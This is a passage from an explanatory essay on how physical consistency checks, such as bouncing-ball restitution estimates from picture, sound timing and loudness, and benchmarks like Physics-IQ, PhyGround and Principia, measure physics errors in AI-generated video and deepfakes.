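A bouncing ball shows how the joint check works, because a single number determines most of what one sees and hears. Suppose a ball falls from a height h of 1 metre and keeps a fraction e = 0.8 of its speed at each bounce. It first hits the floor at √(2gh) = 4.43 metres per second, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and leaves at 0.8 times that speed. Height is proportional to the square of speed, so each rebound reaches e² = 0.64 times the previous height. Time in the air is proportional to speed, so each hop lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before.

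Predicting the loudness requires the extra assumption that the amplitude of the sound is proportional to the speed of impact. Each impact is then quieter than the last by 20 log10(1/0.8), or about 1.9 decibels. All the impacts happen at the same spot, so the distance to the microphone, the room and the volume setting affect them equally and do not change this difference.

| Impact | Time (s) | Speed on arrival (m/s) | Height of next rebound (m) | Time to next impact (s) | Loudness relative to first impact (dB) |
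|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.43 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 3.54 | 0.41 | 0.58 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.83 | 0.26 | 0.46 | −3.9 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 2.27 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −5.8 |

A tester can run the calculation backwards and estimate e in three ways. The heights in the picture give √(0.41/0.64), the intervals between the sounds give 0.58/0.72, and the 1.9-decibel drop in loudness from the second impact to the third gives 10^(−1.9/20). All three come to 0.8, apart from rounding.

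These estimates use only ratios, which avoids a problem that Thozhiyoor's team stresses. In a generated clip, nobody knows the ball's true size or whether the footage runs at normal speed, so a height in metres or a fall time in seconds is hard to establish. If the whole clip runs in slow motion, both intervals lengthen by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

The table below applies the three estimates to five imaginary clips. All but the last would pass a casual inspection.

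| Clip | e from heights | e from intervals between sounds | e from loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Everything agrees | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B. Soundtrack of a livelier ball | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C. Same thud at every impact | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| D. Second rebound too high | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| E. Every rebound higher than the last | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In clip B, the picture and the soundtrack are each plausible for a bouncing ball when taken alone. The first two thuds are on time. The third is 0.07 seconds late, which is less than two frames at 24 frames per second, and a tolerant synchronization check might accept it. By the fourth impact, the sound is almost five frames late.

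Clip C passes any timing check, and its thud suits the ball. It fails only because the thud stays equally loud while the ball slows down. A generator that has learned to place a typical bounce sound at each contact would produce something like this.

In clip D the sound is in time with the picture, each rebound is lower than the last, and the impacts get quieter as they should. But the second rebound reaches 0.52 metres and lasts 0.58 seconds, and under normal gravity a hop that high takes 0.65 seconds. For the ball to come down in time, gravity would have to be 27 percent stronger during the second hop than during the first.

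The three estimates of e in Clip E match perfectly, so its picture and sound are consistent. But the estimates are above 1, which is impossible because a ball that nobody pushes cannot gain energy from the floor. Even within a single clip, a tester therefore needs to check both that the channels agree and that the value is physically possible.

Some generated clips contain errors like these. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) regard physical evidence as more durable than visual flaws. In *PIVOT*, they measured a generated clip in which a ball's rebound height grew from 0.64 metres on the fourth rebound to 0.75 metres on the sixth. The time between impact sounds also grew, from 533 to 631 milliseconds, when it should have shrunk. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had judged the clip real, citing the synchronized sound, the ball's path and shadow, and realistic imperfections in the backdrop.

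The two sets of measurements are also inconsistent with each other. A ball needs at least 0.72 seconds to rise 0.64 metres and fall back, so if the scale estimate is right, even the longest of those gaps is too short for the rebounds on screen.

### Where the joint check is weak

Sound adds a channel to the check and also makes it much more precise, because a tester can time impacts more accurately from a soundtrack than from video frames. If a tester can place each visible impact only to the nearest frame at 24 frames per second, the estimate of e from the intervals could lie anywhere between 0.70 and 0.91, so the test would miss clip B's 0.90 on the second and third hops. A soundtrack contains many thousands of samples per second, and if a tester can use it to time each impact to within a millisecond, the uncertainty shrinks to about half a percentage point.

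Loudness gives the weakest of the three estimates of e. An error of 1 decibel in the difference between two consecutive impacts puts e between 0.71 and 0.90. Comparing the first impact with the fourth narrows the range to between 0.77 and 0.83. Real balls also lose a somewhat different share of their speed in hard impacts than in soft ones, so the three estimates are unlikely to match exactly even in a genuine recording.

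In many scenes, nobody can measure the quantities a physical law requires. Much less can be measured in a breaking wave or a crowded kitchen than for a ball on a bare floor. Zheng and colleagues have their system select only laws that are relevant to the event and whose quantities it can estimate, and it can label the outcome "uncertain". It currently measures such things as position, speed, visible area and the timing and level of sounds, but not mass or elasticity. Measurement can be difficult even in simulated scenes. In the PHYRE scenes, objects of irregular shape and similar color made positions too hard to estimate, so Kang's team relied on human judges instead of measuring velocities. Whether a ball passes through a gap may also depend on a single pixel, so a clip can look right and still show the wrong outcome.

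The models in the Kang study were almost as accurate as the measurement allowed at familiar speeds but failed badly at unfamiliar ones, which shows why passing the check in an ordinary scene proves little. A joint audio-video model that copies the nearest case could likewise produce clip A if its training data contained enough balls bouncing from about a metre.

A run of consistent clips is stronger evidence against imitation when recordings of the scenes are rare. A bowling ball on a trampoline or a glass marble dropped down a stone well would be a better test than a rubber ball on a kitchen floor.

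The sceptics' forecast therefore depends on training data always leaving gaps. They expect this because objects, materials, rooms and speeds combine in more ways than anyone has filmed, and they think a model without the underlying rule will go wrong in some of those gaps. A developer could test the forecast by leaving a whole range of drop heights or materials out of a large model's training data, as Kang's team did with speeds, and measuring whether picture and sound still agree in that range. If they did, copying the nearest training example would not explain the result.

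## The view that any physical check stops working as generators improve

Even if generators never learn the laws of physics, their developers may remove the errors that testers can measure and leave the rest. On this view, every check on generated footage eventually stops working, including a check that picture and sound agree. Most of the evidence for this view comes from digital forensics, where analysts have spent more than 20 years trying to tell fake images from real ones.

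### Cues that stopped working

The best-documented case is blinking. In June 2018, *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) proposed exposing fake videos of faces by how rarely the people in them blinked. The software found the face in each frame, cut out the area around each eye and estimated how wide the eye was open. It also used earlier frames, unlike an ordinary image classifier, which judges each frame separately. This helps because the state of an eye depends strongly on its state a moment before, as the survey *Deepfake Detection using Biological Features* (2023) notes.

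Li, Chang and Lyu reported "promising performance" on videos made with the DeepFake face-swapping software. Their benchmark tests measured only how well their method recognized blinks, not how well it recognized fakes. The fakes lacked blinks because the face-swapping programs learned largely from photographs, and people seldom publish photographs with their eyes shut. Developers could fix this by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data, and fakes that blinked soon appeared.

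Malformed hands and garbled lettering also stopped being reliable signs of a generated image. Image generators of 2022 often drew hands with six fingers, probably because hands take up few pixels in most photographs and appear in many poses. They also put nonsense text on shop signs, partly because some of them processed text in chunks that hid the spelling. Both cues circulated mainly as tips for the public, usually without measured accuracy. Better training data and better text processing have since removed most of these errors. Villpress lists counting fingers among the old tricks that are disappearing, and quotes the communication researcher Jeff Hancock as saying that spotting a fake just by looking will "essentially become impossible".

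Experiments support him. In GBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, the forensic scientist Hany Farid describes studies that showed participants examples and told them that half of what they were about to see or hear was fake. They did no better than chance on images, were right about 65 percent of the time on voices, and did a little better on video. Farid also made three clips of his own voice for the interview, one of them with a commercial service that had cloned it from about three minutes of speech. Afterwards he could not tell which was the clone until he noticed that one clip had more reverberation than another.

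The record does not show that physical checks are the first to stop working. In 2018, Li, Chang and Lyu said AI-made faces would challenge older detection methods, including tests of lighting, shadows and reflections, and offered blinking as an alternative. The blinking test soon stopped working, while Farid still uses shadows to detect fakes.

### What Farid changed his mind about

Farid began working on digital forensics at Dartmouth College in 1999, when the field barely existed, and later co-founded GetReal, a company that analyzes suspect media. His interest in physics goes back to the 2004 US presidential election, when an image made from two photographs appeared to show the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. Farid reasoned that people taken from different photographs should be lit differently, so he began testing whether the light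 in a picture was consistent.

Checking shadows for consistent lighting was meant to expose fakes that combined photographs taken under different lighting, but it remains useful for generated images. When a generator that makes a whole scene at once gets the shadows wrong, it has failed to represent the position of the light source correctly. In a May 2026 profile by Kai Kupferschmidt in *Science*, quoted by Longreads, Farid is still working with shadows, lighting, geometry and 3D reconstruction.

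He has lost confidence in his own perception. In WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* (December 2025), he said that people could no longer reliably spot fake images or voices, and he expected the same to be true of video within a year. On June 14, 2026, *The New York Times* published a profile in which, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), he had begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. Three weeks later, WBUR's announcement of a radio interview, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), reported that he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video.

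Farid gave his reasons that June in a Business Insider essay, *I've studied deepfakes for more than 25 years* (2026). He said people can't reliably tell real from fake by sight and hearing. He had expected fakes to become visually indistinguishable from recordings, but "not necessarily computationally indistinguishable". He said generators still get the physics subtly wrong, and analysts can use anything physically implausible as a signal. He said that with mathematical tools and a little time, his team will "figure it out".

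He also worries that an analysis takes about an hour, and by then a fake may have spread to millions of people. According to PYMNTS, he told a class at Berkeley that within 20 minutes "the whole ballgame's basically over". He finds it much harder to authenticate a clip than to expose a fake, because passing many tests does not prove that a clip is real.

Farid demonstrated three of his measured tests in a 2025 TED talk, using a generated picture of four captured soldiers. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'* describes them. One test examines the image's faint residual noise, which forms a star-like pattern in AI-generated pictures but not in camera photos. The others check whether parallel lines share a vanishing point and whether the shadows fit the light. The picture failed all three. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Farid warned that "no forensic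 technique is perfect", so an analyst should not stop after one test.

According to the *Science* profile, he still relied on the geometric tests in 2026. The noise test is more likely to stop working, as the blinking test did, because the star pattern is a by-product of how today's generators work, and a different design might not produce it.

However, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), a summary of the same July interview, reports that fakes are evading tools Farid created to spot them, but does not name the tools. They could be programs trained to recognize particular generators, in which case his tests of shadows and perspective may be unaffected. His statements are therefore strong evidence that people can no longer detect fakes by looking at a clip, but weak evidence about whether measuring it still works.

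### How a clue becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the general argument for expecting measurement to fail too. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A physical mismatch between picture and sound is informative partly because developers have not been trying to remove it. Once they know about a test, they can pass it by teaching the model the physics, but it is often easier to correct only the symptom that the test detects.

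Suppose a generator plays the same thud every time a ball bounces, and a tester publishes a check on loudness. The developer then trains the model to make each thud about 2 decibels quieter than the last. This is correct for a ball that keeps 80 percent of its speed at each bounce, so many rubber balls will now pass. A less bouncy ball that keeps half its speed should get 6 decibels quieter each time, but the model still makes it only 2 decibels quieter. The model's score has gone up, but it hasn't learned to relate loudness to speed.

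Software can automate the process of adapting a generator to pass a check. In his GBH interview, Farid explains the generative adversarial network, an older type of generator in which one network makes an image and a second tests whether it resembles real ones. The first network adjusts its output until it passes. Any check that a computer can run could provide this kind of feedback, and researchers have begun using physics scores to train video generators.

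A forger does not need to train a model to pass the checks. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid points out that someone making a fake file can work on it all day before releasing it. The imitator that passes any one check 80 percent of the time passes 20 independent checks with about 1 percent of its clips. If a forger who can run the same checks generates 300 clips, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one passes all 20, and the forger can publish that one.

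Checks can also lose their value as imitators improve, even if no one specifically tries to pass them. The table below assumes that a faithful simulator passes each check 99 percent of the time and that the checks are independent. The second column gives the simulator's probability of passing 20 checks in a row divided by the imitator's. The third gives the number of consecutive passes needed for this ratio to reach 70.

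| Imitator's pass rate per check | Simulator's advantage after 20 passes | Passes in a row needed for an advantage of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71 times | 20 |
| 90% | 6.7 times | 45 |
| 95% | 2.3 times | about 103 |
| 98% | 1.2 times | about 420 |

In the last row, 20 consecutive passes give a tester almost no information. Requiring 420 consecutive passes would be little use either, since the simulator would achieve that only about 1.5 percent of the time. The tester would have to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, which takes many hundreds of clips and measurements that are hardly ever wrong.

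Measurement error also limits what a check can detect. In the experiment by Kang's group with simulated balls, a velocity check found almost no error at familiar speeds, although the same model failed badly at unfamiliar ones. This is the best evidence that a check can stop detecting errors before a model has learned the underlying physical law.

### Whether a law of physics can wear out

The main reply is that missing blinks and extra fingers came from particular training sets, whereas the laws of physics hold in every scene. A developer can fix missing blinks by adding photographs of closed eyes, but no comparable addition will correct the shadows for every arrangement of lamps, walls and furniture. A model that got every shadow, sound and collision right would be a faithful simulator.

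If generators stopped making physical errors, physical checks would have none left to find. Forensic analysts would lose a way to tell fakes from recordings, but this would be good news for someone who wants to know whether a model simulates events. The forensic record is therefore weaker evidence about world models than it first appears, because analysts drop a cue when fakes no longer show it, whatever the reason. For example, misspelled shop signs stop being a useful cue once generators spell them correctly, whether the generators learned to spell or saw a great many signs.

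Defenders of the pessimistic view answer that nobody tests every physical relation. Every shadow in a frame may point to the same lamp while the echo is wrong. A developer could fix everything that a system like Zheng and colleagues' measures without improving how the generator depicts breaking waves or crowded kitchens.

Random sampling answers part of this objection. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of all physical relations wrong, and a tester picks 60 at random after the model is finished. The chance that it passes all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. This holds however many relations exist, so a small test can be informative about a very large set. But the tester can draw only from relations that somebody knows how to measure, and the result gives no information about the others.

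The test must also include something the developer can't predict. This is hard in court, where Farid says he has to name the specific artifacts he found, because a judge will not accept a computer's word that a clip is fake. A tester of world models can announce the physical law and keep the scenes secret. Announcing the law reveals little, because the laws of shadows and falling bodies have been public for centuries, whereas publishing the blinking test told developers about a defect they may not have noticed. A developer who does not know which lamp, ball or room will come up has to prepare for all of them.

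Developers might prepare a model for every possible check by getting it to learn the physics, or by collecting enough examples to cover whatever a tester is likely to choose. A tester could try to tell which they had done by publishing half of a set of checks and withholding the rest, with different physical relations in each half. Goodhart's law predicts that successive models will improve faster on the published half. If they improved at the same rate on both, the developers would probably be fixing something more general than the errors they had read about.

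## Motion and contact in generated video, and how the errors are scored

Optimists and sceptics both cite how often video generators get physics wrong, but that figure depends heavily on how researchers count the errors. Most counts so far cover motion and contact, meaning how things fall, roll, swing and collide. Some benchmarks compare a generated clip with a recording of the real event, some rely on human or AI judges, and some measure positions and times in the clip and test them against a physical law. These methods catch different errors and do not always rank the same model first.

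### Comparison with a real recording

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ, the best-known benchmark that relies on recordings. They staged 66 small experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a row of dominoes topples toward a rubber duck standing in the middle of it, and in another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow. They filmed each experiment twice with three fixed cameras, which gave them 396 eight-second clips.

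A generator receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description of the scene, and generates the remaining five seconds. The researchers cut the clips where the outcome was still open. In the domino clip, the first domino has tipped but has not yet touched the second. A generator that has only learned that rows of dominoes fall over will probably topple the whole row, but in the real clip the dominoes behind the duck stay up.

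Software then marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next. Because the camera never moves, the marked pixels show where something moved. The main measure is the overlap between the real and the generated clip:

overlap = (area marked in both clips) / (area marked in at least one of them).

Suppose a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels but have only 500 in common. Together they cross 1,500 different pixels, so the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. One version of the measure compares only where motion occurred. Another also compares when it occurred, and a third compares how much motion occurred at each spot, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The researchers also compared pixel values directly, which catches faults such as an object changing color.

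Even two real takes of the same experiment had an average overlap of only 0.68 for place, and 0.54 for place and time together. The researchers therefore scaled the results so that a second real take would score 100. Of the eight generators they tested, all from before 2025, a version of Google's VideoPoet scored highest at 29.5 and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest at 10.0.

Sora's result shows a weakness of the method, which penalizes failures to follow instructions as if they were errors of physics. Sora often cut to another camera angle although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut changes almost every pixel. Motamed and colleagues made the benchmark strict on purpose, and they expected Sora's score to rise substantially if the model learned to keep the camera still.

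The Physics-IQ study's most influential finding is that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. The study measured realism by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video input, a real and a generated clip of the same experiment and asking which one was generated. Gemini identified the generated clip 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to chance, and 86.9 percent of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere. Across the eight generators, the correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant.

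Eight generators are too few to show that realism and physics scores are unrelated. The 95 percent confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.9 to +0.4. The correlation is negative only because of Sora, the most realistic generator, which lost points for its camera cuts. Among the other seven, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.2. The study does show that a generator can look convincing and score badly, so realism cannot substitute for a physics test.

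Volunteers' judgments broadly matched the Physics-IQ scores. When they had to pick the more plausible of a real and a generated clip, they chose the generated one in 3 of 200 comparisons. When they compared pairs of generators, they preferred the one with the higher score in three of four pairings. In the fourth, the scores differed by only 1.3 points.

### What an audit of Physics-IQ corrected

Developers soon began to report Physics-IQ scores for new models and to tune models for the benchmark. By June 2026, the highest published score had reached 62.6. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, published that month, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark, with two of its original researchers as advisers, and found problems in more than half of its 198 test clips.

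Some of the problems were in the prompts, 69 of which were unclear or wrong. One described a ball rolling out of a pipe toward a rubber duck but gave no hint of the ball's speed, so a generator could reasonably let it stop halfway. The auditors wanted a person who read the prompt and saw the first frame to be able to predict the outcome, without the text giving it away. They also adapted the wording to each generator's guidelines and described the fixed camera in more detail.

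In 59 clips, the recording contained motion unrelated to the experiment. For example, the mechanical grabber kept moving after it released an object, and the software treated this motion as something a generator should have predicted. The auditors froze the affected parts of the picture.

They also changed the formula. The original divided averages for the whole collection by each other, so an experiment whose two takes differed a lot could never earn full marks. The new score applies to one clip at a time:

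score = ¼ × (o₁/O₁ + o₂/O₂ + o₃/O₃ + E/e).

Here o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the generated clip's three overlaps with the first real take, and e is its pixel error. O₁, O₂, O₃ and E are the same quantities for the second real take. Each fraction is capped at 1, so a clip that matches the first take as well as the second take does gets the full score.

The auditors ran six generators on both versions, with four sets of clips each. The two columns use different formulas, so only the rankings within each column can be compared.

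| Generator | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of generators swapped order. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, partly because it had gained the most from the irrelevant motion in the recordings. The new formula on its own changed no ranks, so the prompts and the recordings had caused the problem. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), which tested a set of specially trained models in October, also found the same order under both formulas, with scores between 28 and 46.

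The most troubling result was the drop in Sora 2's score on the original benchmark. One run in October 2025, shortly after its release, scored 42.8. A run in December scored 13.5, and four runs in April 2026 averaged 12.7, all with the same prompts and scoring. The 30-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst generators in the table. Camera movement probably explains much of it. The pixel error rose more than eightfold, and new prompts that reduced the movement doubled the April score to 25.3. Sora 2's ability to model physics may not have changed at all, but comparing a rival's April score with Sora 2's October score would have led to the wrong conclusion.

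The audit could not remove the main limitation of the method, which is that the method treats one recording as the right answer. A dropped sheet of paper may flutter left or right, but a clip loses points if its outcome is equally possible but different from the recording, as Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the benchmark does not check whether energy or momentum stays constant. The benchmark compares a clip with a recording and never compares the parts of the clip with one another, so it cannot detect the disagreements that a cross-modal check is meant to find.

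### Judgement by people and by AI models

Human raters can accept any outcome that looks possible, and they don't need a recording of the real event for comparison. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 raters in what they believe is the largest human study of physics in generated video. Eight generators each made one clip for each of 250 prompts, 2,000 in all. Raters scored clips from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the prompt, whether events happened in a sensible order and whether objects persisted. They also scored how well each clip followed two to four physical laws that applied to the scene, from a list of 13 covering solid bodies, fluids and light. Scoring the laws separately matters because a stream of water can flow convincingly while the amount of water shrinks.

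To guard against careless ratings, the researchers hid the names of the generators, showed the clips in random order and gave each person only about 13. They then discarded the answers of 107 people, based on signs such as identical scores for everything or large disagreement with other raters.

The larger version of Wan 2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1 tied for the highest score, 3.28 out of 5, although Wan was better at solid bodies and Veo was much better at fluids. Averaged over all eight generators, solid bodies (falling, pushing and colliding) scored lowest at 2.79, followed by fluids at 3.08 and light at 3.24.

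PhyGround's prompts, unlike those of the Physics-IQ audit, include the expected outcome. Lin and colleagues expanded "A ball rolls across a table," for example, so that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This gives raters a clear standard, but it also includes the answer in the generator's input. A good score shows that a generator can depict a physical outcome when asked for it, which is easier than predicting one. It does not show whether the ball fell because the generator modeled the physics or because it followed the text. Researchers can investigate that question with anti-physics prompts, which ask for impossible events.

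When two people rated the same two clips, they preferred the same one 73 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Averages across raters were much steadier. The researchers split the raters at random into two halves, ranked the generators separately with each half, and repeated this 100 times. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.93, and typically ordered two or three of the 28 pairs of generators differently. Leaving out 30 percent of the raters shifted a generator's score by about 0.03, while using only 20 raters shifted it by about 0.2. Two generators near the bottom of the list, Cosmos 2B and LTX-2, differed by 0.02, so even a study of this size is too small to show which is better.

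Raters can also agree on a wrong score. If none of them can spot an error, as with a single block sliding down a ramp, a large panel will still produce a very stable score.

Because human studies are slow and expensive, many benchmarks use an AI judge instead. The wording of the judge's instructions can affect the scores more than the clips do. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the fluid scenes in PhyGround an average score of 1.86, while people gave them 3.57. On the same clips, its average rose to 3.29 when the researchers added a short list of things to look for, then fell to 2.84 when they also asked it to write out its reasoning.

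Lin and colleagues trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on human ratings of seven generators and tested it on an eighth, Veo 3.1. Its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone can download the judge and run it unchanged, so its scores are repeatable, unlike those of a commercial model.

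This measure of bias compares only average scores. If people give one clip a 1 and another a 5, a judge that gives both a 3 has no bias, although it has missed the difference between a bad clip and a good one. PhyJudge-9B's low bias therefore shows that it is neither too harsh nor too lenient toward Veo 3.1 overall, but not that it can pick out the faulty clips.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested that ability in four general-purpose AI models. They combined real recordings with scenes from a physics simulator, some correct and some with one deliberate violation, such as a long pendulum that swings faster than a short one. They avoided faulty clips from video generators because these often contain visual glitches that would reveal the answer. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right about two thirds of the time. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55 percent, and two versions of Qwen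 scored 54 and 50 percent. Random guessing on a balanced set would score 50 percent.

As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 90 percent of the time about whether a heavier block stretched a spring further than a lighter one, which a viewer can check in a single frame. It was right only 47 percent of the time about two cylinders rolling down ramps, where the judge has to compare arrival times. An AI judge may thus be adequate for errors that show in a still picture but close to useless for errors of timing.

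### How ratios cancel the unknown scale

Direct measurement replaces opinions with numbers but, as with the bouncing ball, a tester does not know the true scale or playback speed of a generated clip. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests relationships in which the unknown scale cancels out.

A rolling ball is a good example. If a ball of radius R rolls without slipping, each full turn of 2π radians moves it forward by its circumference, 2πR. A ball that turns at ω radians per second must therefore travel at

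v = ωR.

Suppose one pixel represents m metres and the clip has n frames for each second of the event. A tester can measure only the speed v′ in pixels per frame, the rotation ω′ in radians per frame and the radius R′ in pixels. The true values are v = v′mn, ω = ω′n and R = R′m, and so

v / (ωR) = v′mn / (ω′n × R′m) = v′ / (ω′R′).

Both unknowns cancel, so the ratio should be 1 in any clip of a rolling ball, including one in slow motion, provided the camera films from the side and playback speed is constant.

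The software turns each error into a score with the formula

s = 1 / (1 + e/a),

where e is the size of the error and a is a tolerance that the researchers set for each test. An error equal to the tolerance gets half marks. Imagine a generated ball with a radius of 40 pixels that turns 0.1 radians per frame. It should move 4 pixels per frame. If it moves 6, the ratio is 1.5 and the error is 0.5. With the tolerance of 0.25 for this test, the score is 0.33. A second measure, which compares the two speeds frame by frame, gives 0.51, and the average makes 42 points out of 100.

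Similar reasoning works for other kinds of motion. A ball thrown at 45 degrees reaches a height of v²/4g and lands at a distance of v²/g, so the height is always a quarter of the distance, whatever the throwing speed or the strength of gravity. A dropped ball has fallen distances proportional to 1, 4 and 9 after one, two and three equal intervals, so the distances it falls during each interval are in the ratio 1:3:5.

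Cancelling the scale also cancels some errors. A ball that races down a gentle slope at an absurd speed passes the rolling test if it spins fast enough. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the scale in *WorldBench*. Their software uses a checkerboard in the scene to work out positions in three dimensions, then estimates physical constants from the motion. On their own recordings of falling objects, it measured a gravitational acceleration of 9.78 metres per second squared; the true value is 9.81. They report that generators tend to draw a believable arc for a thrown ball but do not accelerate it at the right rate. This approach can express an error in physical units, but it works only in scenes prepared for it.

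WorldBench also has a set of tests scored by overlap with the correct video, and the scores depend heavily on clip length. One version of NVIDIA's Cosmos averaged 0.45 over the first 33 frames and 0.26 over all 121, because small errors add up. A model that generates short clips can therefore look better than one that generates long ones.

### What the Last Exam found

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, has 40 tasks, most of them on motion, liquids, heat, electricity and magnetism, and five on optics. They prepared a starting image and a prompt for each task, and eight generators each made four clips per task, for a total of 1,280. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest overall score, 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX 1.5 came last with 18.81.

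An AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, rates each clip on whether the necessary objects and events stay visible. This rating makes up 15 percent of the clip's score. The physical measurements make up the other 85 percent, but they count only if the rating is at least 80. A clip with steady, clearly visible objects and completely wrong physics can therefore still get up to 15 points.

| Task | What the software compares | Best generator | Average of eight |
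|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid in connected vessels | Final levels on both sides | 99.0 (VBVR, based on Wan 2.2) | 96.5 |
| Two blocks on a tilting board | When each block starts to slide | 98.5 (Cosmos 3 Super) | 62.7 |
| Bouncing ball | Heights and durations of successive hops | 90.8 (Seedance 2.5) | 57.2 |
| Pendulums of different mass | Periods of the two pendulums | 80.4 (Seedance 2.5) | 53.1 |
| Rolling ball | Speed and rotation | 75.6 (Seedance 2.5) | 36.0 |
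| Free fall | Distances covered in equal times | 34.5 (Cosmos 3 Super) | 26.6 |
| Ball thrown at 45 degrees | Height and distance | 39.0 (MiniMax H3) | 17.7 |
| Head-on collision | Momentum before and after | 26.1 (MiniMax H3) | 15.2 |
| Block sliding up a rough ramp and back | Acceleration up and down | 28.8 (MiniMax H3) | 14.9 |

The free-fall score of 26.6 overstates how well the clips follow physics, because nearly 15 of those points came from the AI model's check, which every clip passed by keeping a ball in view. The physical measurements alone averaged 13.9 out of 100. A ball falling at constant speed would score about 12 on the test of distances.

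The bouncing-ball task compares two of the earlier estimates of a ball's bounciness, one from the heights of its hops and one from their durations. Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 all scored above 80 on it but below 30 on free fall. They had apparently learned to make each hop lower and briefer than the last, in about the right proportion, but not to make the ball speed up correctly within a single fall. This is what one would expect of imitation, since the shrinking hops are the most visible feature of a bouncing ball. The free-fall test is also stricter, which accounts for some of the difference in scores.

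Scores on different tasks are hard to compare because some tolerances are stricter than others. For the connected vessels, the tolerance is the full height of the frame, so a clip can score 96 out of 100 even if the liquid settles with the two levels a tenth of the frame apart, which most viewers would notice. The eight generators averaged 96 on this task, and all of them scored above 93. For free fall, the tolerance is 10 percent. An error of 62 percent scores 14 with the free-fall tolerance and 62 with the vessel tolerance. The high vessel scores are therefore weak evidence that generators have mastered hydrostatics.

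In the tilting-board task, the software awards 70 percent of the physics marks if neither block moves, because the two blocks behaved alike, so a generator can do fairly well by producing a still picture.

### Comparing two objects in the same clip

The benchmark that Thozhiyoor and colleagues released in September 2026, Principia, also relies on ratios, but it takes them between two objects. It covers eight phenomena with 529 scenes that the researchers filmed under controlled conditions or derived from such recordings by editing the background and lighting. Each generator receives the first frame and a prompt. The software tracks both objects and calculates, for each, a quantity F that should come out the same. The score is

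S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

If two blocks should reach the bottom of their ramps together but take 20 and 30 frames, the score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Moderate errors therefore still score fairly high. For the two phenomena in the last rows below, the score is the share of scenes in which the object that should go farther does.

| Phenomenon | What should hold | Best generator | Real recordings |
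|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Light and heavy blocks slide down in the same time | 0.85 (Omni) | 0.96 |
| Rotational inertia | A hollow cylinder rolls down slightly later than a solid one | 0.78 (Omni) | 0.94 |
| Pendulum | Period grows with the square root of length | 0.55 (Omni) | 0.90 |
| Gravity | Height of fall grows with the square of time | 0.54 (Wan 2.2 14B) | 0.93 |
| Restitution | Both balls rebound to the same share of their height | 0.50 (Wan 2.2 14B) | 0.98 |
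| Spring | Stretch grows in proportion to mass | 0.38 (Veo 3.1) | 0.88 |
| Projectile | The ball released higher lands farther away | 0.25 (Veo 3.1) | 1.00 |
| Momentum | The ball released higher pushes its block farther | 0.07 (Cosmos 2.5 2B) | 1.00 |

Wan 2.2 14B had the highest overall average on Principia, 0.419. Google's Omni averaged 0.409 and Veo 3.1 averaged 0.379, while the smaller Cosmos 2.5 was lowest at 0.148. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of general video quality. The two scales have different units, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the generators' VBench scores were nearly the same, while the best Principia score was nearly three times the worst. This is better evidence than the Physics-IQ correlation that a quality score does not measure physics.

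The low averages also need interpretation, because a clip gets 0 if an object does not move in roughly the expected direction. An average of 0.42 could mean that about half the clips failed this requirement and the rest scored 0.8. On momentum, a generator that moved the blocks by random distances would move the correct block farther about half the time, so scores of 0 to 0.07 suggest that most clips failed the direction requirement. In some clips, the balls jumped onto the blocks instead of pushing them.

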